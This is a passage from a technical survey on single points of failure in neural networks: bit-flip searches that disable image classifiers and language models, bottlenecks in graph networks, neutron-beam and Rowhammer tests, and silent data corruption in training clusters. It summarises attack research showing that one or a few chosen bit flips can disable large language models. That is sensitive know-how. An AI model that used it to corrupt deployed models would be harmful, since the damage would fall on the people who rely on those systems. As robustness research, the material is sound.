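If 10,000 random injections cause no disasters, we can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 weights are disastrous when corrupted in this way. In a model of this size, that could still be as many as about two million weights.

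Random injection is much better at finding large vulnerable targets than small ones. The highest exponent bit makes up a sixteenth of the bits in a 16-bit model, so 10,000 flips hit it about 625 times. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, so 10,000 flips among the experts' weights would land in them about five times. But most of the damage from removing these three came from one weight in each, which random flips would almost certainly miss.

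BinFI, a tool that Li and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, searches for critical bits on the assumption that larger errors generally do more damage. If flipping one bit corrupts the output, flipping a higher bit that causes a larger error should too, so a binary search can find the boundary between harmless and critical bits without testing every bit. BinFI found 99.56% of the safety-critical bits in the programs tested, with much less computation than random injection. This method reduces the number of bits to test in each value, but searching a large language model also requires a way to choose which of its billions of weights to test.

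## Worst-case searches: how few bit flips disable a model

Randomly injected bit flips almost never hit a model's few critical bits, so researchers also search for those bits directly. These worst-case searches estimate the fewest flips that can disable the model, not the damage to expect from an average error.

Random bit-flip tests and worst-case searches can give very different impressions of the same model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 1,000 trials on Llama-2-7B with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each trial flipped about 15.5 million random bits, and perplexity rose above 100 in only one trial. Yet flipping only one particular bit raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800.

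Testing every set of bits is impossible. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has 93.5 million bits in its weights, which gives about 10^94 sets of 13 bits. Searches therefore take shortcuts, and their results depend on which ones. Most of the experiments below changed weights in software, so they measure how fragile a model is, not how easily a real fault could reach a particular bit.

### Image classifiers

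Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced progressive bit search, which uses gradients to estimate which flips would do the most damage, makes the most damaging one, and repeats. Thirteen flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 categories, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, studied single flips in 32-bit floating-point weights. They tried every bit in eight small classifiers of handwritten digits. In seven of these, about half the weights had a bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth. They also examined 11 larger networks by sampling. One flip could cut accuracy by over 90% in most of the 19 models, according to the abstract, or in all of them, according to the introduction. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2025), in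 *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, cut a graph network's accuracy by 17% with a single flip.

### Deep Neural Lesion

Progressive bit search needs sample inputs and many runs of the network. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) showed that a much cruder method often works. The method, Deep Neural Lesion, flips the signs of the largest weights in a network's first few layers without using data or running the network. A variant runs the network once, on random input, to refine its choice of weights.

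Flipping the signs of ten chosen weights cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of 48 image classifiers, while 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm in many of the same networks. A weight's depth in the network mattered as much as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, a classifier whose largest weights are in its late layers, reversing the sign of the largest weight cut accuracy by only 0.13%, but reversing the largest in the first ten layers cut it by 93.9%.

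An extra bit flip can partly repair the damage from earlier ones, as an extra failure can in the layers of Qwen3-8B. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips cut accuracy by 81.3%. Adding a third flip in the same small image filter as one of the first two reduced the drop to 47.0%, because the two errors in that filter partly cancelled. A third flip in a different filter increased the drop to 94.0%.

Galil and colleagues also tested three language models that reason before answering. The table shows their accuracy on 50 MATH-500 problems, with all flips in the first five transformer blocks.

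| Model | Intact | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 0% (2 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | 4% (28 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 0% (17 flips) |

Fifty problems are too few to measure small differences, but chance can't explain a fall from 39 correct answers to none. The two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B were in different experts, one in layer 1 and one in layer 3. The damaged model kept repeating the same sentence.

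A faulty expert can ruin text even when the router sends it few tokens. In a related test, Galil and colleagues flipped one exponent bit in an expert that processed only 4.14% of the tokens. The output was gibberish from the start, although the first few generated tokens did not go through that expert. Some of the prompt's tokens did, and attention probably spread the error from those tokens to the generated ones.

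### Reversing a weight and removing it

Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight w turns it into −w, which is a change of 2w. Setting the weight to zero is a change of only w. At the end of successful training, changing one weight by Δ raises the loss by roughly

increase in loss ≈ ½ × H × Δ²

where H measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. Removing the weight therefore costs about ½Hw² and reversing it about 2Hw², or four times as much. Suppose a weight contributes 3 to the score for the right answer and the rest of the network contributes 1, so that the network is right whenever the total is positive. Removing the weight lowers the score from 4 to 1, and the answer is still right. Reversing it lowers the score to −2.

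The formula holds for small changes and ignores how weights interact, so it only roughly predicts what happens at a choke point. The seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with reversal doing less harm than removal.

In 8-bit integers, by contrast, the top bit usually counts as −128, so flipping it shifts a weight by 128 steps whatever its size. The largest possible weight, 127, becomes −1, which practically removes it. A negligible weight of 2 becomes −126, among the largest in its matrix by magnitude, so a flip can turn a harmless weight into a damaging one.

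### Language models in other number formats

In Huang and colleagues' random tests, integer models recovered from bit flips better than models in any floating-point format. Targeted searches show that an integer model can still have single points of failure.

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights for single bit flips that push accuracy below the guessing rate. They tested each model on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether film reviews are positive or negative. In bfloat16, one flip was enough in all 14 tests. With flips restricted to 8-bit integer weights, one was enough in 11 tests, and the other three needed three to seven flips.

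The integer models had fewer fatal bits. Guo and colleagues tried the 100 most promising flips in each round of the search. On MMLU, they found 8 to 53 individually fatal flips in each bfloat16 model, but only two in each of six integer models and none in the seventh, Gemma3-12B. A random flip is therefore less likely to be fatal in an integer model, though one well-chosen flip is often still enough to disable it.

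They considered only flips that left a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, so these failures differ from most of the damage in random floating-point tests, which came from flips of the highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit can disable a model with almost no search. Galil and colleagues found that one random flip of this kind left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6% accuracy.

Many of the damaged models scored 0% on MMLU, below the 25% that guessing would give, presumably because they no longer produced a valid answer. A flip chosen for its effect on MMLU also cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on other tests, from 23% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 32% on ARC-Easy.

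The number of fatal bits researchers find depends heavily on the search method. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on 8-bit weights by flipping each method's top 64 bits one at a time. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who traced name movers in GPT-2 Small.) The table shows how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to 100 or more.

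| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Lesion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep Neural Lesion, one-run variant | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| GDF | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 62 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 37 | 4 |

Deep Neural Lesion, which had disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B with two flips, found almost no damaging flips here. The integer encoding is a likely reason. The method picks the largest weights, and flipping the top bit of a very large integer weight moves it close to zero instead of reversing its sign. The ablation experiments showed that most large weights can be removed with little effect.

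Flipping the same bits can also damage other models built on the original. Wang and colleagues took the bit positions that AttentionBreaker had selected in Llama-2-7B and flipped the bits at those positions in three vision-language models based on it. Each of the 64 flips at least halved accuracy on questions about images.

Liu and Chen's random trials allow a rough estimate of how many fatal bits a model has. Each trial flipped every bit with a probability of 0.0003. If a trial fails whenever it hits at least one of m fatal bits, and never otherwise, then

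failure rate = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^m

Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials, which implies about 115 fatal bits among roughly 52 billion. A single random flip would have about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one of them. Llama-2-7B failed once in 1,000 trials, which implies about three fatal bits, though the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

But Wang and colleagues found at least 64 in Llama-2-7B, enough to cause about 19 failures in 1,000 trials. The two teams converted the weights to integers differently, which may explain the gap. A scale factor turns the stored integers back into weights, and flipping the top bit changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale factor. Wang and colleagues used one factor for a whole matrix, so one unusually large weight makes every top-bit flip in that matrix more damaging. Liu and Chen used a separate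 factor for the weights feeding each output, which confines the effect to those weights. Knowing only that a model uses 8-bit weights is therefore not enough to judge how fragile it is.

### Are the fatal bits in super weights?

Some of the fatal bits may be in super weights. Super weights are typically in early down-projections, and Guo and colleagues found many of Llama-3.1-8B's fatal bits in the down-projection of layer 1. They don't give the bits' positions within that matrix, so the bits can't be matched with known super weights. When they excluded the matrix from the search, they still found 18 fatal bits, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. In Gemma3-12B, the fatal bits clustered in layers 11 to 17.

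The two experts that Galil and colleagues damaged in Qwen3-30B-A3B are probably super experts. Both bit flips were in down-projections, within the range of layers where Su and colleagues found that model's super experts, and the damaged models repeated themselves in a similar way. Comparing the two teams' lists of experts would confirm this or rule it out.

Other fatal bits are outside super weights. Liu and Chen took random trials that had failed and replayed the flips individually until one reproduced the failure. They verified one such bit in each of three models, and none was in a down-projection. In Llama-2-7B, the bit was in the matrix that computes the vectors an attention block averages, and in Qwen2.5-7B, it was in a gate-projection.

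What the three had in common was an unusually large input. The error that a changed weight adds to a matrix's output is

error in output = input × change in weight

All three weights multiplied inputs that ranked in the top 0.3% of their layer by peak size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the input reached 141, so an error of 0.1 in the weight would shift the output by 14.1. The weight may not have done anything important before the flip. If setting it to zero proved harmless, it would be a single point of failure when corrupted but not when removed.

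### Upper bounds

If a search disables a model with 13 flips, the smallest damaging set has at most 13 bits. Rakin and colleagues needed 11 flips to disable ResNet-50, and the one-run variant of Deep Neural Lesion, by Galil and colleagues, later needed only one. Galil and colleagues list identical results for 8-bit and full-precision weights, so it is unclear which version they tested. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a search that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. Guo and colleagues did this with one flip, although they also allowed flips in the few weights that remain in floating point.

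Even repeating the same search can change how many flips it needs. Rakin and colleagues ran theirs five times on an 8-bit ResNet-32, each time with different sample images, and needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips. A search can also need more flips when it has more bits to choose from. Deep Neural Lesion disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B with two flips when restricted to the first five blocks, but needed seven when it could choose from all layers.

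A search that finds no damaging flips is therefore no evidence that a model is robust. In an earlier study, Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy on SST-2 after 500 sign flips, but Guo and colleagues then reduced it to 0% with a single flip. Four of the five methods in the table above found no fatal bit in Gemma-2-2B, but progressive bit search found four. Progressive bit search can also miss fatal bits. It needed 2 to 18 flips to disable each of Liu and Chen's eight models, although at least three of those models have a bit that is fatal by itself.

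Verifying one fatal bit shows that the smallest damaging set is a single bit, but not how many fatal bits the model has. Only testing every bit can answer that with certainty, and Hong and colleagues found this feasible only for networks with fewer than 100,000 weights. They estimated that testing VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would take 942 days on their computing cluster. Testing all 52 billion bits of an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B at one per second would take about 1,650 years.

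## Graph neural networks: critical nodes, edges and shared weights

A graph neural network passes information between the nodes of its input graph along links called edges. It can have choke points in the input graph, where a single node or edge may carry all the information passing between two regions, and in the model, which reuses the same trained weights at every node.

### Message passing

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, write one layer's update of node i as

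new h_i = φ( h_i, Σ_j Â_ij × ψ(h_i, h_j) )

Here h_i is the node's vector, ψ computes the message from node j, and φ combines the summed messages with the vector the node already had. Â is the normalized adjacency matrix, which sets how much each message counts. Its entry is zero if i and j share no edge. Otherwise it is

Â_ij = 1 / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1))

where d is a node's number of edges. The extra 1 counts a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself.

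Information moves one edge per layer, so each node in a two-layer network can only use information from within two edges. Removing a node from the graph therefore affects only nodes within that distance. A wrong weight in φ or ψ can corrupt the result at every node at once, because all nodes share these weights. This is a common-cause failure, and running thousands of nodes in parallel doesn't protect against it.

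### Over-squashing

Information from distant nodes may fail to arrive even when the network has enough layers. Alon and Yahav (2020) called this over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. The number of nodes within reach often grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the vector that holds their information stays the same width.

One experiment tested for a bottleneck in graph neural networks using binary trees. Each leaf had a label and a number, and the root had to output the label of the leaf whose number matched its own. All the information flowed toward the root. With four levels of edges and 16 leaves, a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, got only 70% of its training examples right. With five levels, none of the four designs tested fitted the training data perfectly.

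Two of the designs succeeded at four levels. These two can weight incoming messages by relevance, so at the last step the root can ignore the branch that doesn't contain the answer and store only half as much. Each of the root's two neighbours is still a single point of failure for half the leaves.

Alon and Yahav also took existing models for QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules, and connected every atom to every other in the last layer only. The average error fell by 42%. A fully connected layer also gives each atom a summary of the whole molecule, so the gain may not come only from relieving a bottleneck.

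Topping and colleagues measure over-squashing by how much a node's vector changes when a distant node's input changes slightly. If α and β are the steepest slopes of φ and ψ, and x_s is the input at node s, then after r layers, where r is the distance between the two nodes,

|∂h_i / ∂x_s| ≤ (αβ)^r × (Â^r)_is

The last factor is an entry of Â^r, the r-th power of the matrix Â. It is the sum of the weights of all r-step routes from s to i, where a route's weight is the product of the entries of Â along it. In a tree where every node has three edges, each step away from s multiplies the entry by 1/4, so it is 1/256 for a node four steps away.

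A small entry means weak influence unless α and β are large enough to make up for it. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large entry doesn't guarantee strong influence. The formula also doesn't cover the problem in the tree test, where a vector may respond to every leaf and still be too narrow to keep 16 messages apart.

### Two groups joined by one edge

Suppose a graph has two groups of ten nodes. Every node is connected to every other node in its group, and a single edge, the bridge, connects the two groups. Counting its self-loop, each node has 10 connections, except the two at the ends of the bridge, which have 11.

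Two ordinary nodes in different groups are three steps apart, and only one route of that length connects them. It leads to the near end of the bridge, across it, and on to the other node:

1/√(10 × 11) × 1/11 × 1/√(11 × 10) = 1/1210

The three-step entry between two ordinary nodes in the same group is about 1/10, nearly 120 times as large, because many routes connect them. Removing the bridge makes the entry between the groups zero, however many layers the network has. Removing the node at either end of the bridge has the same effect on the remaining nodes. The bridge is therefore a minimal cut set of size one for communication between the groups, and so is each of its end nodes. A second bridge between two other nodes would double the entry between the groups to 1/605 and keep them connected if either bridge failed.

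More layers would also strengthen the connection. With roughly a hundred layers, the entries within and between groups would all approach 1/20. But every node would then receive almost the same mixture of information from all the nodes, so the network could hardly distinguish them, a problem called over-smoothing.

### Locating bottlenecks

Topping and colleagues locate bottlenecks with a quantity they call balanced Forman curvature. For an edge that isn't part of any triangle or four-sided loop, and whose ends both have other edges, it is

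curvature = 2/d_i + 2/d_j − 2

Triangles and four-sided loops containing an edge raise its curvature because they provide ways around it. The bridge in the example has a curvature of 2/10 + 2/10 − 2 = −1.6, while an edge between two ordinary nodes has a curvature of 1.11. Topping and colleagues prove that if an edge's curvature is close enough to −2, the node at one end has, on average, little influence on many of the nodes two steps away.

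Curvature is not a reliable test for single points of failure, however, because negative curvature indicates that many nodes on both sides of an edge have to share it, not that cutting the edge would split the graph. In a simple chain of nodes, cutting any inner edge splits the chain, but each of these edges has a curvature of 2/2 + 2/2 − 2 = 0.

Effective resistance is better suited to finding edges whose loss splits the graph. It treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and accounts for all routes. The resistance between an edge's two ends is exactly 1 if the edge is their only connection, as in the chain and at the bridge, and lower if another route exists. Inside the groups of ten it is 0.2. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for resistance-based methods can grow with the cube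 of the number of nodes, which is a serious obstacle on large graphs.

### Does losing a hub or a bridge reduce accuracy?

In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed that networks dominated by a few highly connected hubs stay connected when they lose random nodes but break apart when they lose the hubs. Messages in a graph neural network can't cross a gap in the graph, so on a graph with such hubs, most nodes must still be able to exchange information after random nodes are lost, but not after the hubs are lost.

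Deleting hubs can break up a large graph, but it may not reduce a network's accuracy as much. A two-layer network passes information across at most two edges, so it doesn't use most of the paths that hold a large graph together. Normalization also reduces the weight of a hub's messages. If a node has four edges, a message from another node with four edges has a weight of 1/5, while one from a hub with 100 edges has a weight of 1/√(5 × 101), or about 1/22. Losing the hub therefore removes little of what each neighbour receives. Topping and colleagues cite earlier findings that GCNs tend to be more stable when changes affect nodes with many edges. Designs that add up messages without normalizing them don't have this protection. A direct test would delete hubs from the graph of a trained network and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random nodes.

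Rewiring experiments, which change a graph's edges to help information flow, provide indirect evidence. Topping and colleagues' method, SDRF, adds edges around those with the most negative curvature and can remove those with the most positive. On Cornell, a small graph of linked web pages, the best setting removed edges equal to a third of the original number and added 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.6%. Many of Cornell's edges must therefore be redundant, at least for a network trained on the altered graph, but a network already in use could not adapt to losing them.

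SDRF improved accuracy on all nine datasets in that paper. In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) tested it again alongside BORF, which uses a different definition of curvature, and EGP, which replaces the graph in every second layer with an artificial, well-connected one. The table shows the best accuracy at any depth from 2 to 64 layers, except for Peptides-func, which is measured by average precision.

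| Dataset | Original graph | SDRF | BORF | EGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 75.5% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 75.7% |
| PubMed (citations) | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| Photo (products) | 86.0% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 88.2% | 89.5% | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 60.6% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 50.2% |
| Proteins | 66.5% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 68.1% |
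| Peptides-func | 60.7% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 42.9% |

No method helps consistently. SDRF gains more than six points on Proteins but loses ten on ENZYMES. Kormann and colleagues also checked whether less negative curvature went with higher accuracy, using two definitions of curvature. None of the ten datasets showed a significant positive relationship under both definitions.

They say this is because most of these tasks don't need distant information. Bridges tend to separate communities, and if the members of a community mostly share a label, a node's own community is enough to classify it. They also cite another critique, in which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica call the definition of over-squashing inconsistent and distinguish bottlenecks in the graph from bottlenecks in the computation.

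The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, both teams found that SDRF changed accuracy by less than one point. Topping and colleagues reported their largest gains, such as a rise from 30.3% to 37.1% on a graph of Wikipedia pages called Squirrel, on datasets where connected nodes rarely share a label. Kormann and colleagues did not test those datasets. Tuning may also account for some of the gains. Attali and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that improvements from curvature-based rewiring often depended on favourable settings.

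A bridge can be a single point of failure for communication between two parts of a graph, but its loss affects accuracy only if the answer on one side requires information from the other.

### Random errors in shared weights

In *PyGFI*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022; not the Wang and colleagues cited in earlier sections) studied random hardware errors in graph neural networks. They tested four designs on the Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed datasets. Within each test, every stored bit had the same chance of flipping, and they varied that chance between tests from one in a billion to one in a hundred. For most models, accuracy began to fall at about one flip per million bits. The most tolerant, a simplified GCN called SGC, showed no notable loss on PubMed even at one flip per 10,000 bits.

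The paper calls this strong robustness, because conventional computing typically requires error rates below 10^−15. But these models are so small that few bits flip even at much higher rates. The GCN for Cora has about 23,000 weights, or 740,000 bits at 32 bits each, so an error rate of one in a million flips an average of 0.7 bits per run, and about half the runs would have no errors. SGC on PubMed has 1,500 weights, so a rate of one in 10,000 flips about five bits. Much of the difference between the two models therefore comes from their size, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though SGC also seems to survive more flips.

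Errors in weights did more harm than errors in activations, the values computed for individual nodes. Wang and colleagues explain that a bad activation may affect only its own node and that node's neighbours, while a bad weight can affect every node. The worst case was a bit flip that turned a weight into NaN, the code for an undefined number.

The sparse inputs of citation graphs may be part of the reason. A first-layer weight multiplies one input feature, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. The input is zero for papers without the word, so a wrong weight adds nothing there, however large it is. A shared weight is therefore a common cause of failure only at the nodes that use it. The exception is a weight that becomes NaN, because zero times NaN is NaN, and in ordinary matrix arithmetic the error then reaches every paper.

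### Targeted flips

For some tasks, a network has to recognize the structure of a whole graph, such as a molecule. Graph isomorphism networks (GINs) are designed for this. Each layer computes

new h_v = MLP( (1 + ε) × h_v + Σ h_u )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, ε is a number that can be learned, and the MLP is a small stack of ordinary neural network layers. The MLP has to produce values whose sums remain distinct. If one node's neighbours have the values 1 and 3 and another's have 2 and 2, both sums are 4 and the network can't tell the two apart. If the previous layer's MLP had squared those values, the sums would be 10 and 8.

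Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (*Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, 2023) searched for bit flips that destroy a network's ability to tell graphs apart. They chose inputs for which the intact network gave very different outputs, then flipped the bits that made those outputs most alike. They tested five-layer graph isomorphism networks (GINs) with 8-bit weights on six molecular and two social-network datasets. Fewer than 33 flips on average made the output nearly random, while flipping randomly chosen bits did little damage.

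Progressive bit search, developed for image classifiers, had made the same kind of network seem much harder to disable. In a preliminary test, it needed 953 flips to disable a GIN that predicts whether molecules inhibit HIV. On a set of toxicity tests, it had not disabled the network even after 2,662 flips. It looks for flips that increase the error on the training task, and evidently missed the more damaging bits as a result. The new search had a smaller advantage elsewhere. On one of the social-network datasets the two methods did equally well, and on the other the older search slightly outperformed one of the new method's two variants.

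The gradual bit search of Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao provides weaker evidence of choke points. The single flip that reduced a graph network's accuracy by 17% was in the second layer of GraphSAGE, another common design. Accuracy on Cora fell from 79.8% to 66%, so the 17% is a relative loss. On PubMed, one flip lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 71%. But the search and random flips differed by only one percentage point in five of the paper's six comparisons. In the sixth, a network with attention on Cora, accuracy fell to 51% with the search and 74% with random flips. The method picks weights at random within a layer and uses gradients only to choose which bit to flip, so it can easily miss the most critical weights.

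In node classification, Wang and colleagues found the first layer far more sensitive than the second, while Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao found deeper layers more vulnerable in most designs. They probably differ because the layers receive different numbers of flips. Cora has 1,433 input features and seven classes, so nearly all of a two-layer network's weights are in the first layer, which receives nearly all the flips at equal error rates. Per flip, the second layer can be more fragile. In GraphSAGE on Cora, accuracy was 76% after 22 flips in the first layer and ten points lower after one flip in the second.

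### Added edges and their side effects

Adding edges can relieve a bottleneck in a graph, but concentrating many new edges on a few nodes creates new bottlenecks, according to *Revisiting Over-smoothing and Over-squashing Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2022). A rewired graph can have shorter routes and still depend more on a few nodes than the original did.

Denser graphs also take more computation and, as Attali and colleagues point out, can speed up over-smoothing. The amount of rewiring varies widely between methods. In tests by Topping and colleagues, a method based on random walks added 30 times as many edges as Cora originally had and reached an accuracy of 83.2%, while SDRF reached 82.8% after adding and removing about 1% of the edges.

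Some methods remove edges from dense regions to compensate. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that without a safeguard this can isolate a node or split the graph, which is the failure that rewiring should prevent. Rewiring can also hurt if the task depends on the original edges, as it may with chemical bonds.

### Virtual nodes

A virtual node is an extra node connected to all the others, so any two nodes are at most two steps apart. In a common version, it averages all the node vectors in each layer and sends the result back to every node.

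Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, analyse the effect through commute time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one node to another and back. Long commute times go with over-squashing. Their formula gives these values for the two groups of ten, without self-loops:

| Pair of ordinary nodes | Without virtual node | With virtual node |
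|---|---|---|
| In different groups | 255 steps | 75 steps |
| In the same group | 36 steps | 40 steps |

The virtual node makes trips between groups much shorter but trips within a group slightly longer, because the walk sometimes leaves the group through the hub. In a graph where every node is already connected to every other, it only makes trips longer. Southern and colleagues found that adding a virtual node usually reduced average commute times in graphs from four real datasets of peptides, small molecules and images.

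Accuracy improved less consistently. Adding a virtual node to a GCN raised average precision on MolPCBA, a large set of molecules, from 20.2% to 24.2%, but made almost no difference on two other benchmarks, MolHIV (76.1% and 76.0%) and PPA (68.4% and 68.6%). The method is limited partly because the average gives every distant node the same influence. Southern and colleagues let each node exchange messages with its neighbours before the averaging, so that influence could depend on the graph's structure. This raised accuracy on the image set CIFAR10 from 70.3% to 76.1%.

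A virtual node makes a graph neural network more tolerant of lost connections but more vulnerable to corrupted values. In the two-group graph, the groups now lose contact only if both the bridge and the virtual node fail. Together these form a minimal cut set of size two, whereas the bridge alone was a minimal cut set before the virtual node was added.

But the virtual node also carries errors to nodes they could not otherwise reach. An error in one node's vector normally spreads one edge per layer, but through the virtual node's average it can reach every node within two layers. In a graph of 20 nodes, an error of 1 shifts the average by only 0.05, which is probably harmless. A flipped exponent bit can produce an error of 10^38, which is still enormous after dividing by 20. An error in the virtual node's own vector isn't divided at all. Southern and colleagues measured accuracy with the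 virtual node working, so their results don't show how much its failure would degrade a trained network.

Several newer designs avoid a single global hub. *LEED* (2026) describes earlier work that uses multiple local virtual nodes, and Attali and colleagues describe "fractal nodes", each attached to only part of the graph. *Learn When and Where to Connect* (2026) adds virtual nodes as needed in each layer, on the grounds that hubs already communicate well while nodes with few edges can benefit from extra ones. Each additional virtual node adds edges and computation. Multiple hubs provide redundancy only where their memberships overlap. If all of a node's long-distance routes go through one local hub, that hub is still a single point of failure for those routes.

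## Faults observed in hardware tests and deployed systems

The practical risk from a choke point, whether it is a weight, an expert or a hub in a graph, depends on how often faults reach it. Neutron-beam tests and company records offer some evidence. They involve real faults, so researchers don't have to assume which bits flip or how many, but they seldom show which part of a network a fault reached.

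### Neutron beams

Neutrons from cosmic rays cause some soft errors. At sea level, about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre every hour. A research beam can deliver about a billion times as many, so a chip in the beam receives more than 1,800 years' worth in one minute.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed two types of Nvidia GPU to neutron beams while the GPUs ran image models. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. The team counted a silent error as critical if it changed which objects the model detected or how it classified them. In YOLOv3, an object detector, 21% of silent errors were critical with 16-bit numbers and 27% with 32-bit numbers.

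Turning on error-correcting codes (ECC) reduced silent errors by only 14–22% in the three models tested with and without it. ECC protects memory, but not the circuits that calculate and schedule work. Faults in those circuits can also do more damage, because one neutron often corrupts a whole block of values in a matrix product. Simulations that flip a single bit in a single value don't reproduce these larger errors.

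The paper concludes that ECC does not reduce critical errors, but its figures are hard to reconcile. In YOLOv1, an older detector, 8% of silent errors were critical without ECC and 61% with it. If ECC had removed 21% of the errors, all harmless, the critical share would have risen to only about 10%. Taken literally, the figures mean ECC made critical errors six times as frequent, which seems implausible.

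Another beam experiment does identify a vulnerable part. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, tested image-recognition transformers on a small Google chip that calculates with 8-bit integers. Their 266 hours of beam time correspond to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but that is the number of hours.)

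Coelho and colleagues compared parts of the network by running each one separately in the beam, recording its corrupted outputs and feeding them into the complete model. Transformer layers produced the most errors, though these rarely changed the classification. The patch embedding, which cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector, produced fewer errors, but about 15% of them led to a wrong classification in the smaller of two standard models and 20% in the larger.

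The patch embedding was the only part tested without a residual connection. It also compresses the image, and every later layer depends on its output. This is physical evidence that a part without a residual connection is more critical than its small share of the computation suggests. The models had only three transformer layers, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

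Accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause such flips in the memory of a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights.

Two of the four flips hit a weight's highest exponent bit and reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to cause an average relative loss of over 99%. The team shifted the model's weights randomly in memory between attempts, so it did not need to find a particular weight first. This physical test agrees with the simulations in which the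 position of the flipped bit mattered far more than the choice of weight.

ECC was off in these tests, as it is by default on this card. It would have corrected the single flips, but it is no longer a complete defence on cards with this type of memory. On four such GPU models, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss. The 2025 tests caused no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. All these flips were caused deliberately, so they don't show how often bits flip by accident.

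### Faulty processors in large fleets

Some chips repeatedly make errors because of a lasting defect. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Google traced silent errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores and found them more often than software engineers expect. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that got exponentiation wrong only for particular values. The machine's logs and health data showed no problem. Factory tests miss some of these defects, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the heavy load of training can activate defects in chips that would probably have passed those tests.

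Meta has published two detailed counts of what interrupts the training of large language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, a figure given in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers a later job that used about twice as many GPUs.

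| | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,384 | about 32,000 |
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |
| Caused by the GPUs' main memory | 72 | 155 |
| Caused by silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), including other numerical errors |

Six cases in 54 days is one every nine days. Google estimated a similar rate for training its Gemini models, one every week or two. The later Meta job had a higher share, but this doesn't prove that hardware got worse, because the category also includes NaN errors, which can have other causes.

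Seven servers caused all 37 interruptions in the later job, so these faults were far from independent. A defective server is a shared cause of failure for every part of the network it computes.

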